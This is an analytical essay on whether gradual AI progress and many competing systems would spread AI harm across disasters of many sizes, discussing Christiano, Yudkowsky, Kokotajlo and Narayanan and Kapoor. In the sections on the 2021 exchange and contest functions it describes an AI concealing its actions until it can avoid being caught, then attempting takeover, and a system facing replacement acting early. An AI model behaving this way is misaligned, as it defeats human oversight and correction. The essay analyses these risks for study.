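# Would slow AI progress and many competing AI systems spread harm over disasters of many sizes?

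## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Research on catastrophic AI risk covers very large-scale harm from artificial intelligence, up to human extinction. In its best-known scenario, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than people and takes control of the world. Many researchers now give more weight to a scenario in which AI improves gradually and many companies and states run systems of roughly equal strength. Some writers find this fairly hopeful. They reason that if no system can take control of everything at once, AI will cause accidents, attacks and wars of all sizes, and even the worst of them will probably leave most people alive and in charge.

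The business scholar Amar Bhidé offers a popular relative of this argument in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*. Experts who rank AI with nuclear annihilation, in his view, overlook how gradually and diffusely technology develops, and he puts AI in the company of telephony and vaccines. That goes from the pace of development to the size of the danger in one move. Several steps lie in between:

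1. AI capability grows gradually. Before any very powerful system arrives, people are already using slightly weaker ones.
2. Many systems of similar power exist at the same time, so none can overpower the rest.
3. The systems fail separately. A flaw that turns one of them against people leaves most of the others working.
4. Societies recover from each failure and learn from it, so they meet the next one better prepared.

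If all four hold, harm from AI should come as many disasters of different sizes, and a single event that ends human control or human life should be unlikely.

Support for gradual growth (step 1) comes mostly from the history of other technologies. The website Reducing Suffering argues that whole economies rarely jump because a breakthrough in one component hardly moves the total. In an economy of 100 equally important components, doubling one grows the whole by 1%. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of guns, which started out worse than crossbows and improved through the arquebus, the musket and the rifle. Aircraft and nuclear weapons arrived more suddenly. Few people were working on flight when the Wright brothers made their rapid series of breakthroughs, and a fission chain reaction does not happen until many separate advances come together. People disagree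 about which pattern AI will follow. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that growth would be gradual because someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anyone builds the full version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks that steady progress could still end abruptly.

The answer matters for step 2 as well. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, is about the path to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). It measures a jump by the number of years that progress at its earlier rate would have needed for the same gain. Chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. A much larger jump could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of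 the world, and AI Impacts adds that such an advantage arguably requires a large jump. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has modeled how small a lead could still decide the outcome. Two other proposals concern what happens if nobody pulls ahead. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that rival AI systems would check one another, and Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want to use trade and law to let people live alongside misaligned AI (AI with goals people don't want it to have).

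The argument depends heavily on step 3, as a simple example shows. If ten AI systems each have a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If every failure instead comes from one flaw that all ten share, which engineers call a common-cause failure, there is a 90% chance that nothing fails and a 10% chance that all ten fail at once. The average is one failure a year in both cases. Independence alone does not quite establish the argument's conclusion, because it makes small failures common and a general failure almost impossible, but also makes mid-sized disasters very rare. For mid-sized disasters to be more common, single failures have to differ greatly in size, or a failure has to spread to some other systems and then stop. There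 is little evidence on whether real systems fail alone, but some comes from the agent incidents of 2026, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The French AI safety centre CeSIA argues for step 4 in its textbook. It says that when AI develops slowly, people who find a fault in their safety methods can adjust them before AI becomes much more powerful, and institutions have time to coordinate. This assumes that somebody notices the fault and has a reason to act on it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Jan Kulveit have both written about harm that builds up without a takeover that people could react to, and Christiano and Andrew Critch have written about slow failures involving many AI systems. We can also test the conclusion itself, not only the steps, against the sizes of past wars, the prospects for wars between states armed with AI, and Ryan Greenblatt's estimate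 of how many people an AI takeover would kill.

### Severity distributions

A severity distribution gives a probability to disasters of each size, from minor harm to extinction. The most severe are total outcomes, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The usual term in the literature, existential risk, covers nearly the same outcomes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the potential for human extinction or for an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Bostrom's definition includes all intelligent life that originates on Earth. The terms differ in unusual cases, such as one where AI systems ruled forever and treated people very well. That would be a total outcome, but people could disagree about whether humanity's potential had declined.

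The table compares two distributions for the severity of the worst AI disaster in a century, one in each column. The numbers are invented.

| Worst AI disaster of the century | Continuum of severity | Two-peaked distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm (under 10,000 deaths) | 40% | 86% |
| 10,000 to 1 million deaths | 25% | 2% |
| 1 million to 100 million deaths | 15% | 1% |
| More than 100 million deaths, with eventual recovery | 10% | 1% |
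| Total outcome | 10% | 10% |

A continuum of severity puts substantial probability on the middle sizes, here 50%. A two-peaked (or bimodal) distribution puts nearly all the probability on little harm and on total loss, with only 4% in between. Both columns give total loss the same 10%, so a continuum is not necessarily the safer forecast. Anyone who uses the four steps to argue that extinction is unlikely would also need to show separately that the probability in the bottom row is lower.

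The columns do differ in how likely a large disaster is to be total. Suppose we know only that the worst disaster will be bigger than those in the top row. The chance that it is total is then 10 in 60 (about 17%) on the continuum and 10 in 14 (about 71%) on the two-peaked distribution. Hoping for a warning shot, a limited AI disaster that leads people to act against a larger one, therefore makes much more sense on the continuum.

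Real severity distributions can have more awkward shapes. Researchers have fitted power laws to past wars, for example. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a fixed power of that size, so very large events stay possible. Deaths are also only one measure of severity. In a partial disempowerment, people lose much of their power but keep a lasting and meaningful share, and this belongs somewhere in the middle of the table even if nobody dies.

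### Onset and outcome

A catastrophe's onset is how fast it arrives, and its outcome is how much people lose in the end. The two are separate, and it is easy to imagine either a fast or a slow onset leading to either a large or a small loss.

| | Partial outcome | Total outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden onset** | AI trading programs crash the world's stock markets in an afternoon; regulators reopen them a week later | One AI system becomes far more capable than people within days and takes control of the world |
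| **Gradual onset** | Over decades AI systems take most jobs and many government decisions, but voters keep a real say | AI systems gain influence in companies, armies and states year after year, until people can no longer take it back |

The top row has some mathematical support. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses AI systems that fluctuate near a critical threshold and can jump across it. The paper describes conditions under which such jumps come with heavy-tailed damage, meaning damage that varies enormously in size and includes rare extremes. This analysis is theoretical and not backed by accident records, but it is enough to show that a sudden jump does not determine the size of the harm.

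A catastrophe can also unfold at a different speed from the technology that causes it. In Critch's "Flash economy" scenario, several AI systems become superintelligent within months, but the first year seems wonderful to people, with free housing and food for many. After that, the machines' factories use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

### Slow takeoff

A takeoff is AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. As AI Impacts summarises him, slow ones take decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. In much of the later debate, "slow" instead means that capability grows without sudden jumps, so that slightly weaker systems are in use before each new level arrives. Growth of that kind may still be quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff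 Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. That is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

Christiano defined slow takeoff using a measurable quantity, world output. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and likewise over eight years before it doubles in two. The four years have to end before the one year begins, since otherwise any economy that doubled in a year would pass automatically. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a "slow" takeoff would be unprecedented in economic history. Any takeoff that fails the test counts as fast, although *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* also includes a third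 view, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles in a single year.

The test can also mislead, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains. Suppose AI makes up 1% of world output and quadruples every year while the rest of the economy stands still. If total output starts at 100, it reaches 103, 115, 163 and 355 after one, two, three and four years. It more than doubles in the fourth year, before any four-year doubling is complete, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test even though the AI sector grew at a steady rate throughout. Step 1 of the argument depends on the absence of jumps, and output figures are an indirect and rather late sign of that.

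### Takeover, and the number of systems

A world is multipolar if several AI systems, or their owners, have comparable power, and unipolar if one dominates. A takeover here means that AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) uses the word more loosely, for any scenario in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. Under that definition, a takeover doesn't require a moment of seizure, and the bottom right cell of the grid counts as one.

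They sort seven well-known scenarios by three variables:

- **Speed.** Does capability jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest?
- **Number of systems.** Does one AI system take over, or do many?
- **Alignment.** What unwanted goals do the systems pursue, and how did they get them? Developers may have trained a system on the wrong objective, say maximum production, which it then faithfully pursues (outer misalignment). Or the system may have picked up some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown (inner misalignment).

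The list leaves out size of harm because Clarke and Martin collected only scenarios that end in takeover. Five of the seven scenarios are slow, and four of those five involve many AI systems. They also cite a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers what an existential catastrophe from AI would look like, supposing one had happened. The median respondent put half the probability on three of the scenarios, two of which are slow and involve many systems. So experts do not regard the combination of slow progress and many systems as safe. But these scenarios cannot show how often that combination leads to takeover, because the collection leaves out cases where takeover doesn't happen.

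### Why slow does not entail partial

Even the best argument that slow progress would keep disasters partial rules out only one route to a total disaster. The argument is that if only a large jump can produce a decisive strategic advantage, then without jumps nobody gets one, and nobody seizes the world alone. But the model in *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* allows a coalition of AI systems, possibly including people, to hold the advantage together, and such a coalition can form among systems that could not overpower humanity on their own.

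Gradual growth also doesn't guarantee that the later stages will be mild. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats continuous takeoff as a claim about the period before very rapid growth begins, which is compatible with very rapid growth afterwards. On this view, serious problems, perhaps existential ones, appear before the point at which older scenarios begin. Danger can also increase suddenly while capability grows steadily. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives the example of a hypothetical AI that gains one IQ point a day and still passes rather quickly from sometimes outwitting people to reliably doing so.

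*Catastrophe through Chaos* describes a scenario in which many actors are involved, takeoff is slow enough for people to keep a lot of influence, and most governments know that something terrible could happen at any moment. Each actor behaves plausibly given its incentives and the time pressure, but they fail to coordinate, one of several crises gets out of control, and the damage is irreversible. This requires neither a coalition nor a sudden shift. Steps 1 and 2 hold for most of this story, but step 4 fails because society has had warnings and still cannot act on them together.

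## Christiano, Yudkowsky and whether steady progress could end abruptly

The best-known defence of step 1, gradual growth, is Christiano's 2018 essay. Its argument that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would come first also needs the premise that this version would already be very valuable. Christiano thinks it would transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the full version. If a company can raise money for an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much for an AI that only transformed it, and earned profits in the meantime. Each new level of ability would then arrive in a world that the previous level had already changed.

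Hardly anyone disputes that precursors exist, but Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued in a written chat about how much those precursors matter. Yudkowsky gave the example of the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it became self-sustaining, the pile was almost self-sustaining but produced next to no power. He concluded that a precursor can exist without mattering much to anybody.

### The 2021 exchange

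Yudkowsky argues that 95% of a technology often produces less than 10% of its effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, yet they have far less than a tenth of the impact on their environment. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. Technology has to produce ability, and ability has to produce effects on the world. At either step, a small gain in the first can bring a very large gain in the second.

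He expects a steep stretch in AI progress partly because of feedback. In a nuclear chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the number of new neutrons per old one. With a factor of 0.999, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 after 10,000 generations, while with a factor of 1.001 they grow to about 22 billion. AI systems that design better AI systems might behave similarly. Progress would die out if each improvement led to slightly less than one further improvement, and accelerate if it led to slightly more than one.

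A small gain in ability could also cause an abrupt change in behaviour if an AI with unwanted goals waits until it can avoid being caught. Suppose it can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It would expect them to catch it, so it does nothing, and they see a well-behaved system. Once it can hide everything, it attempts a takeover. For the severity of disasters, this may be the most important point in the exchange, because step 4 relies on people learning from limited failures and an AI that waits doesn't produce any. The conversation then turned to investment and growth and never really returned to this point.

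Yudkowsky doesn't expect the economy to give much warning either. In his main forecast, world output grows by about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. He thinks rules and permits, rather than a lack of cleverness, hold back most of the economy. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. In his view, AI would transform the economy only once it could get around the bureaucracy, and an AI that capable could also end the world.

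Christiano answered much of this. He argued that chimpanzees tell us little about what happens when engineers try to make AI useful, because evolution didn't select them for usefulness. The program AlphaGo broke the trend in the board game Go when DeepMind, a large laboratory, entered a field of individual programmers, and even that jump was equal to only a few years of progress. He expected far less room for such jumps in an industry that had already spent trillions on research.

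He also pressed Yudkowsky on how AI would speed up AI research. At some point, he argued, AI will double the productivity of the whole field. It might double it again six months later, then again three months after that, and so on. AI should overtake human researchers at about the time it improves things as fast as they do. He asked why AI would have no effect on research until the day it could double its own ability in ten seconds. He added that if one system can explode in capability within a day, an earlier system could have done so within a month, and would have got there first.

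Yudkowsky's examples show that nearly identical technologies don't always have nearly identical effects. Christiano's reply depends on the field being crowded, with investors already backing every path that looks profitable. Yudkowsky objected that even rich fields have neglected areas. The Wright brothers' aircraft, for example, accounted for a tiny share of all spending on transport. Christiano allowed an exception. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research and one day that changes. Whether progress stays steady therefore depends partly on what companies and governments decide, and it could end abruptly even if the technology itself has no thresholds.

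### A test with no second attempt

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of the book's central arguments doesn't depend on a jump in capability. However smoothly AI improves, there is a period before any AI could defeat humanity and a period after. Engineers can develop and test their safety methods only in the earlier period, when people survive a failure and can study it. They then have to rely on the same methods in the later period, when nobody survives to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with space probes, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. Many probes have failed despite the testing.

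Methods that worked on the last AI that could not seize power may fail on the first that could, even if the two are almost identical, because their situations differ. An AI that would lose has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about its goals. Developers can stage a fake opportunity to seize power and watch what the AI does, which works as long as the AI can't tell it from a real one.

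The idea that there is only one test is harder to defend. It would hold if a narrow line separated AI that would certainly lose from AI that would certainly win. But if successive systems have a 10% chance of winning, then 20%, then 40%, people face many dangerous tests over several years. Some early attempts might fail in public and cause serious but not total harm, so disasters of intermediate severity would have some probability.

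### What the two sides disagree about

The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an interview in which Christiano says people in AI safety roughly agree that progress will probably have exploded by the time human-level AI exists. He places the main disagreement in the years before that. On this reading, Yudkowsky's old argument about self-improvement shows only that AI better than people at everything relevant, including AI research, would be sufficient for very fast growth. The two sides disagree about how growth gets there from today's much slower rate. Yudkowsky's view requires a threshold along the way, where systems stop fizzling out and start to improve themselves without limit.

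Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a short page of notes, treats the shape of progress before takeoff as completely separate from the speed of takeoff, so a gradual start could come before an abrupt end. The page quotes Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably begin in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". This mixed scenario keeps some of the benefits that Christiano hoped for from slow takeoff. People would see well in advance that AI was going to transform the world, and policy-makers would have time to respond. But safety methods tested on earlier systems might not work on the new kind of system, and whoever crossed the threshold to fast takeoff first could still have an enormous advantage.

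The 2021 exchange mostly supports this reading. Yudkowsky was willing to consider a world in which many companies compete, progress comes from many small innovations and everybody knows where to invest, and he still expected everyone to die. But he and Christiano disagree about the last stage. Christiano claims that a month-long explosion would come before a day-long one, which affects how that stage begins and how many others would have similar systems at the time. Kokotajlo's model of how small a lead could decide the outcome is about that second point.

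### How smooth growth can give an abrupt result

Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars often use a contest function, which turns relative strength into a chance of winning. A common version is

P(win) = R^k / (1 + R^k)

Here R is the power of one side divided by the power of the other, and k measures how decisive an advantage is. If the sides are equal, each wins half the time whatever k is. A side twice as strong as the other wins 67% of the time if k is 1 and 97% of the time if k is 5.

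Suppose that R is the power of AI systems relative to the people who oppose them, and that it doubles every year.

| Time | R | P(win) if k = 1 | P(win) if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years before equal power | 1/32 | 3% | almost 0% |
| 2 years before | 1/4 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 year before | 1/2 | 33% | 3% |
| Equal power | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year after | 2 | 67% | 97% |
| 2 years after | 4 | 80% | 99.9% |
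| 5 years after | 32 | 97% | almost 100% |

R grows at the same steady rate in both columns. The chance of an AI victory rises from 3% to 97% in ten years if k is 1, and in two years if k is 5. The odds of winning, P/(1 − P), equal R^k. Raising them from 1/32 (about 3%) to 32 (about 97%) multiplies them by 1,024, which takes 10/k doublings of R.

Chess's Elo rating system uses a function of this kind, in which a 400-point lead multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. If a program starts 600 points behind a champion whose strength stays fixed, and its rating rises steadily by 600 points a year, its expected score against the champion goes from about 3% to about 97% in two years.

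Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have military capabilities "almost as great" is about R, and the formula can give a very different P. A side with 90% of its rival's power wins 37% of the time if k is 5, but only 11% if k is 20.

Growth may not stay steady either. In the exchange, Christiano spoke of doubling times that shrink from 12 months to 6 and then 3. If R kept to that pattern, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, ten doublings would take just under two years. At k = 1, the change from 3% to 97% would then take about as long as it does at k = 5 with steady growth. At k = 5, the two doublings around equal power would take about five weeks if they were the fifth and sixth in the series. Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. No real process can keep halving its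 doubling time forever, so the pattern could hold for a limited period at most.

Nobody has measured k for a conflict between AI systems and people. A surprise first strike would raise it if the other side were left unable to respond. A shared weakness would also raise it. For example, if most power stations ran the same piece of software, an attacker who could break into one could break into them all. k would also be higher if the conflict consisted of many separate clashes. Suppose the stronger side wins each clash with probability two thirds, and whoever wins most of 51 independent clashes wins the conflict. The stronger side then wins the conflict about 99% of the time, because luck averages out over many clashes.

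Other things would lower k. Even an AI that plans far better than people needs time to build or capture factories. People have armies and farmland in many places, and some equipment is not connected to any network. The weaker side also has a fair chance in a conflict decided by one unpredictable event, such as a storm or a defection. If defenders survive the early clashes and learn from them, or other AI systems take their side, R itself falls. Yudkowsky's forecast assumes an AI that has already improved itself enormously and has advanced nanotechnology, so in his scenario R is so large that k hardly matters.

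The formula gives an AI's chance of winning a contest, but it doesn't predict whether the AI will start one. If k = 1 and an AI tries once a year, beginning when its chance is 3%, it fails about four times on average before it succeeds. Each failure warns people, though some of these warnings would probably be terrible. An AI that waits for a 95% chance gives no such warnings, even though k is low and the table shows a slow change. It is unclear whether AI systems would wait. A system whose developers are about to replace it might prefer a 10% chance now to no chance later. If there are many systems, a few impatient ones are enough to produce early failures.

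A threshold like Yudkowsky's is harsher than any ordinary contest function. Perrier's model has such a threshold, with no loss below a critical value and possibly huge losses above it, but this suddenness is mostly an assumption. In the worked example, the system settles at the low point of the curve x³ − αx, and α is the quantity that crosses the threshold. For positive α, the low point is at √(α/3), which moves away from zero steeply as α rises, but without a jump. So the example doesn't by itself show that real AI systems would have such a threshold, or that crossing one slightly would do great damage.

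### The record since 2023

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that progress on this index has been about 15 points a year since April 2024, around 90% faster than before. There is no sign of a sudden jump in scores.

The change in pace is harder to classify. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a sudden jump in the rate of progress as a discontinuity, as well as a sudden jump in ability, so a near doubling of the rate might qualify. But average rates before and after a chosen date can't show how suddenly the rate changed, and Christiano expects progress to accelerate anyway.

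Scores on single tests rise much less smoothly. ARC-AGI-1 consists of small visual puzzles whose rule the solver has to work out from a few examples, and people find most of them easy. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, language models took about four years to get from 0% to 5%, the score of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 reached 76%, but the general index showed no similar jump.

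With about 170 times as much computing, o3 reached 88%. The main difference from GPT-4o was that OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering. In 2021 Yudkowsky had imagined AI systems that only start to work well once somebody adds a missing technique. Christiano replied that this happens all the time in individual projects but not at the frontier, where people have already made the easy gains. o3's result suggests that a new technique can still bring large gains at the frontier, at least on a particular test. It doesn't show that such gains would carry over to research or war.

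Christiano has been right that the average improves steadily, but Yudkowsky has a point that individual abilities can jump. An average of many abilities moves smoothly even if each of them jumps at some time, much as a whole economy does. The index is the better guide if an AI needs a broad range of abilities to take control, but it provides little reassurance if the AI needs only one or two that people have not yet seen, such as complete concealment.

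There is less evidence on feedback from AI research. Christiano predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would improve step by step and greatly speed up programming before anything world-ending. He thought Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, was a far better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. Coding assistants have since improved through many versions, and programmers now use them widely.

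Yudkowsky asked in the exchange whether Christiano's doubling had to include even the journal editors who approve papers. Christiano answered that he meant the output of the whole field, with whatever bottlenecks it has. By that measure, an assistant that saves programmers half their time may speed up AI progress much less than it speeds up programming.

The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI took over a quarter of the working time in AI research and did its part instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.33 times as fast. Doubling the speed, which was Christiano's marker, would require AI to take over 50% of the working time. A share of 90% would make research ten times as fast, and 99% a hundred times, so a steady rise in automation could bring most of the acceleration at the very end.

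Christiano answers this in his essay. He expects that by the time people leave a process completely, they will have been adding modest improvements to its output, not slowing the rest of it down. This is plausible for programming, where people can stop checking routine code once it is reliably good. It seems less plausible where an experiment takes months or a manager has to approve each step. Step 1 fits the record since 2023, because slightly weaker coding assistants came first and people used them. That record can't yet show how the feedback behaves when the human share becomes small.

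### Whether slow adoption removes the abrupt stage

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that most of this debate is misdirected. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that there are speed limits on inventing AI methods, on turning them into products, and on the spread of those products through society. New capabilities have no large effects until people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that major economic and social effects will take decades, as quoted in Second Thoughts' newsletter essay *Lab vs. Life*. If they are right, institutions would have time to adapt to each change, and a sudden advance in a laboratory would not cause a sudden increase in harm.

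*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from the same year, explains why self-improvement plays almost no part in the argument. An AI that can improve its own design still faces outside obstacles such as regulation, liability and the habits of organisations. The guide also warns that quick deployment can hide slow adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures predate the systems of 2026, but they show that people can have access to a tool without relying on it.

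Yudkowsky agrees that bureaucracy keeps clever technology out of the economy, which is why he expects output to stay on trend until the end. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI will have its effects slowly, while Yudkowsky infers that the economy will show no warning signs. The difference is whether the most dangerous uses of AI need anybody's permission. A hospital has to approve a diagnostic system before doctors rely on it, but a developer can use a new model for its own research on the day it finishes training, and a model that steals computing power does so without approval.

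Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument for this case, which is that people can keep AI under control without a scientific breakthrough, even if its goals are wrong. They recognise that slow adoption and successful control are different claims, and a reader can accept one without the other. The claim about control matters more for the end of a gradual takeoff.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, centred its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on self-improvement. The reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make present estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. It also doubts that caution keeps adoption slow where the stakes are high, and cites the chatbot on the social network X that called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after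 an untested update. This is rather weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because their examples of slow, safety-conscious adoption were things like medical devices, which regulators treat differently from a chatbot on a social network. It does show that a company can change a system with a huge audience overnight without being slowed by any of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions can be tested more directly. They expected AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that human ability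 comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that expert teams with fairly simple software can already get almost all the accuracy the data allow. The prediction about persuasion matters more to whether steady progress could end abruptly, because an AI could use persuasion to get past the human gatekeepers on whom Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits depend.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) makes a more basic objection that doesn't depend on self-improvement or a fast takeoff. It argues that AI would not be continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects arrived gradually at first, and that even a slow transformation can be unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they use "normal" to describe how technology affects society, and that they never promised small effects. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement,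 and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole picture, not just the details. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere near self-improvement.

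## Kokotajlo's model of how small a lead could decide the outcome

Step 2 of the argument assumes that many developers will have similar systems even when AI progress becomes very fast. People usually expect this because they compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, when technology improved continuously in many countries and firms, which bought or stole each other's inventions. If AI develops in the same way, the leader will always have only slightly weaker rivals that can join forces against it. One project would apparently have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to pull far ahead of them.

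Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted most of this picture, including Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more. This estimate covers only the ability, since the project might be too cautious or too ethical to use it. He worried that the leading project's own AI might be misaligned and use the lead for itself.

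### From 30 years to a few months

Kokotajlo starts from the history of war. He applied chess's Elo ratings to states and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, enough to win about 90% of the time. He thought it was also about 400 points stronger than the entire world had been in 1910. He also thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. In a battle between fighter planes built 30 years apart, the newer planes would win until they ran out of ammunition.

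No state ever had a 30-year lead over all its rivals, so the great powers kept one another in check. But Kokotajlo assumed that the advantage from a lead depends on how much technology changes during it. If progress is 10 times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 years used to. If it is 100 times as fast, that much change takes a little under four months.

lead needed = 30 years / speed-up

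Readers of the essay questioned the 30-year figure. They argued that a Germany moved back to 1910 would have lost its foreign suppliers, and that the industry of 1910 might not have produced enough fuel for its tanks. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and rebuilt its economy from there. Nobody can test this scenario, but a similar real case, Afghanistan, shows that a lead that wins battles doesn't always bring lasting control. In 2001 the United States invaded a country whose fighters mostly had weapons from the 1980s, and 20 years later the Taliban were back in power.

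The leader's initial size also matters. Kokotajlo's main examples are great powers, which already had a large share of the world's military strength. A company with a thousandth of the world's resources would have to double its resources relative to everyone else's about ten times before it matched them. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico with a tiny force. That is a fair example of a small group taking over a large one, although Cortés also had many thousands of local allies.

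### Hoarding and leaks

A simple model in the essay shows why the leader doesn't have to make more discoveries than everyone else combined. Each project publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, and it can use its own secrets and everything public. Suppose one project makes 10 of every 100 discoveries and keeps them secret, while the others publish the 90 they make. The first project can use all 100, but the others can use only 90.

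Rivals can learn a leader's secrets through leaks and spying, but Kokotajlo argued that these would not speed up as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions that would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. Kokotajlo thought a company would do better, because it leaks much less than an entire economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

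A company that hoards its technology also gives up income. Christiano objected that in a fast-growing economy, companies that sold their technology would soon be able to outspend one that didn't. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had survived for years on its parent company's money while losing about a billion dollars a year. A company can also avoid this tradeoff by selling the use of a system without revealing how it works, as most leading AI companies now do.

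Kokotajlo doubted that a coalition of rivals would restrain the leader. He thought AI research depended on a few gifted people talking face to face, so allies would find sharing it harder than ordinary trade. A coalition that did succeed would be one more project that might take over the world.

In Kokotajlo's own scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. One is a year ahead until leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times would give only 5 to 50 years. At the lower end, the lead would be far short of the 30 years he considered enough.

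### The flaw that Kokotajlo found

In early 2021 Kokotajlo published *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a critique of his own essay (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He wrote that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with one measured in clock time. If everyone innovates 10 times faster, a project needs 10 times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

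Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly. Both cars still become much faster, so the second car ends up far fewer seconds behind. The wind represents public discoveries, which help the follower as much as the leader.

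To illustrate the error with invented numbers, suppose the field makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, those 300 secrets give the leader less than a four-month lead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secrets. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

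The example also shows that faster progress doesn't reduce the number of discoveries by which a group must lead to take over. At the old pace, the 30-year lead it needs amounts to 3,000 discoveries. At 10 times that pace, a three-year lead is enough, but it still amounts to 3,000 discoveries. One reader asked whether the power to take over should depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted that his model was a bit janky.

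### What he still believed

Kokotajlo still thought that a 30-year lead would have been decisive at any time since the Industrial Revolution, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were fairly common in technology and plausible in AI. But when a reader suggested that the essay's core claim had survived, he replied that the corrected argument led to something close to the opposite conclusion. The more widely progress is distributed, the more strongly leads shrink by themselves. However, he thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past, because society's ability to spy and copy would not keep up with the technology.

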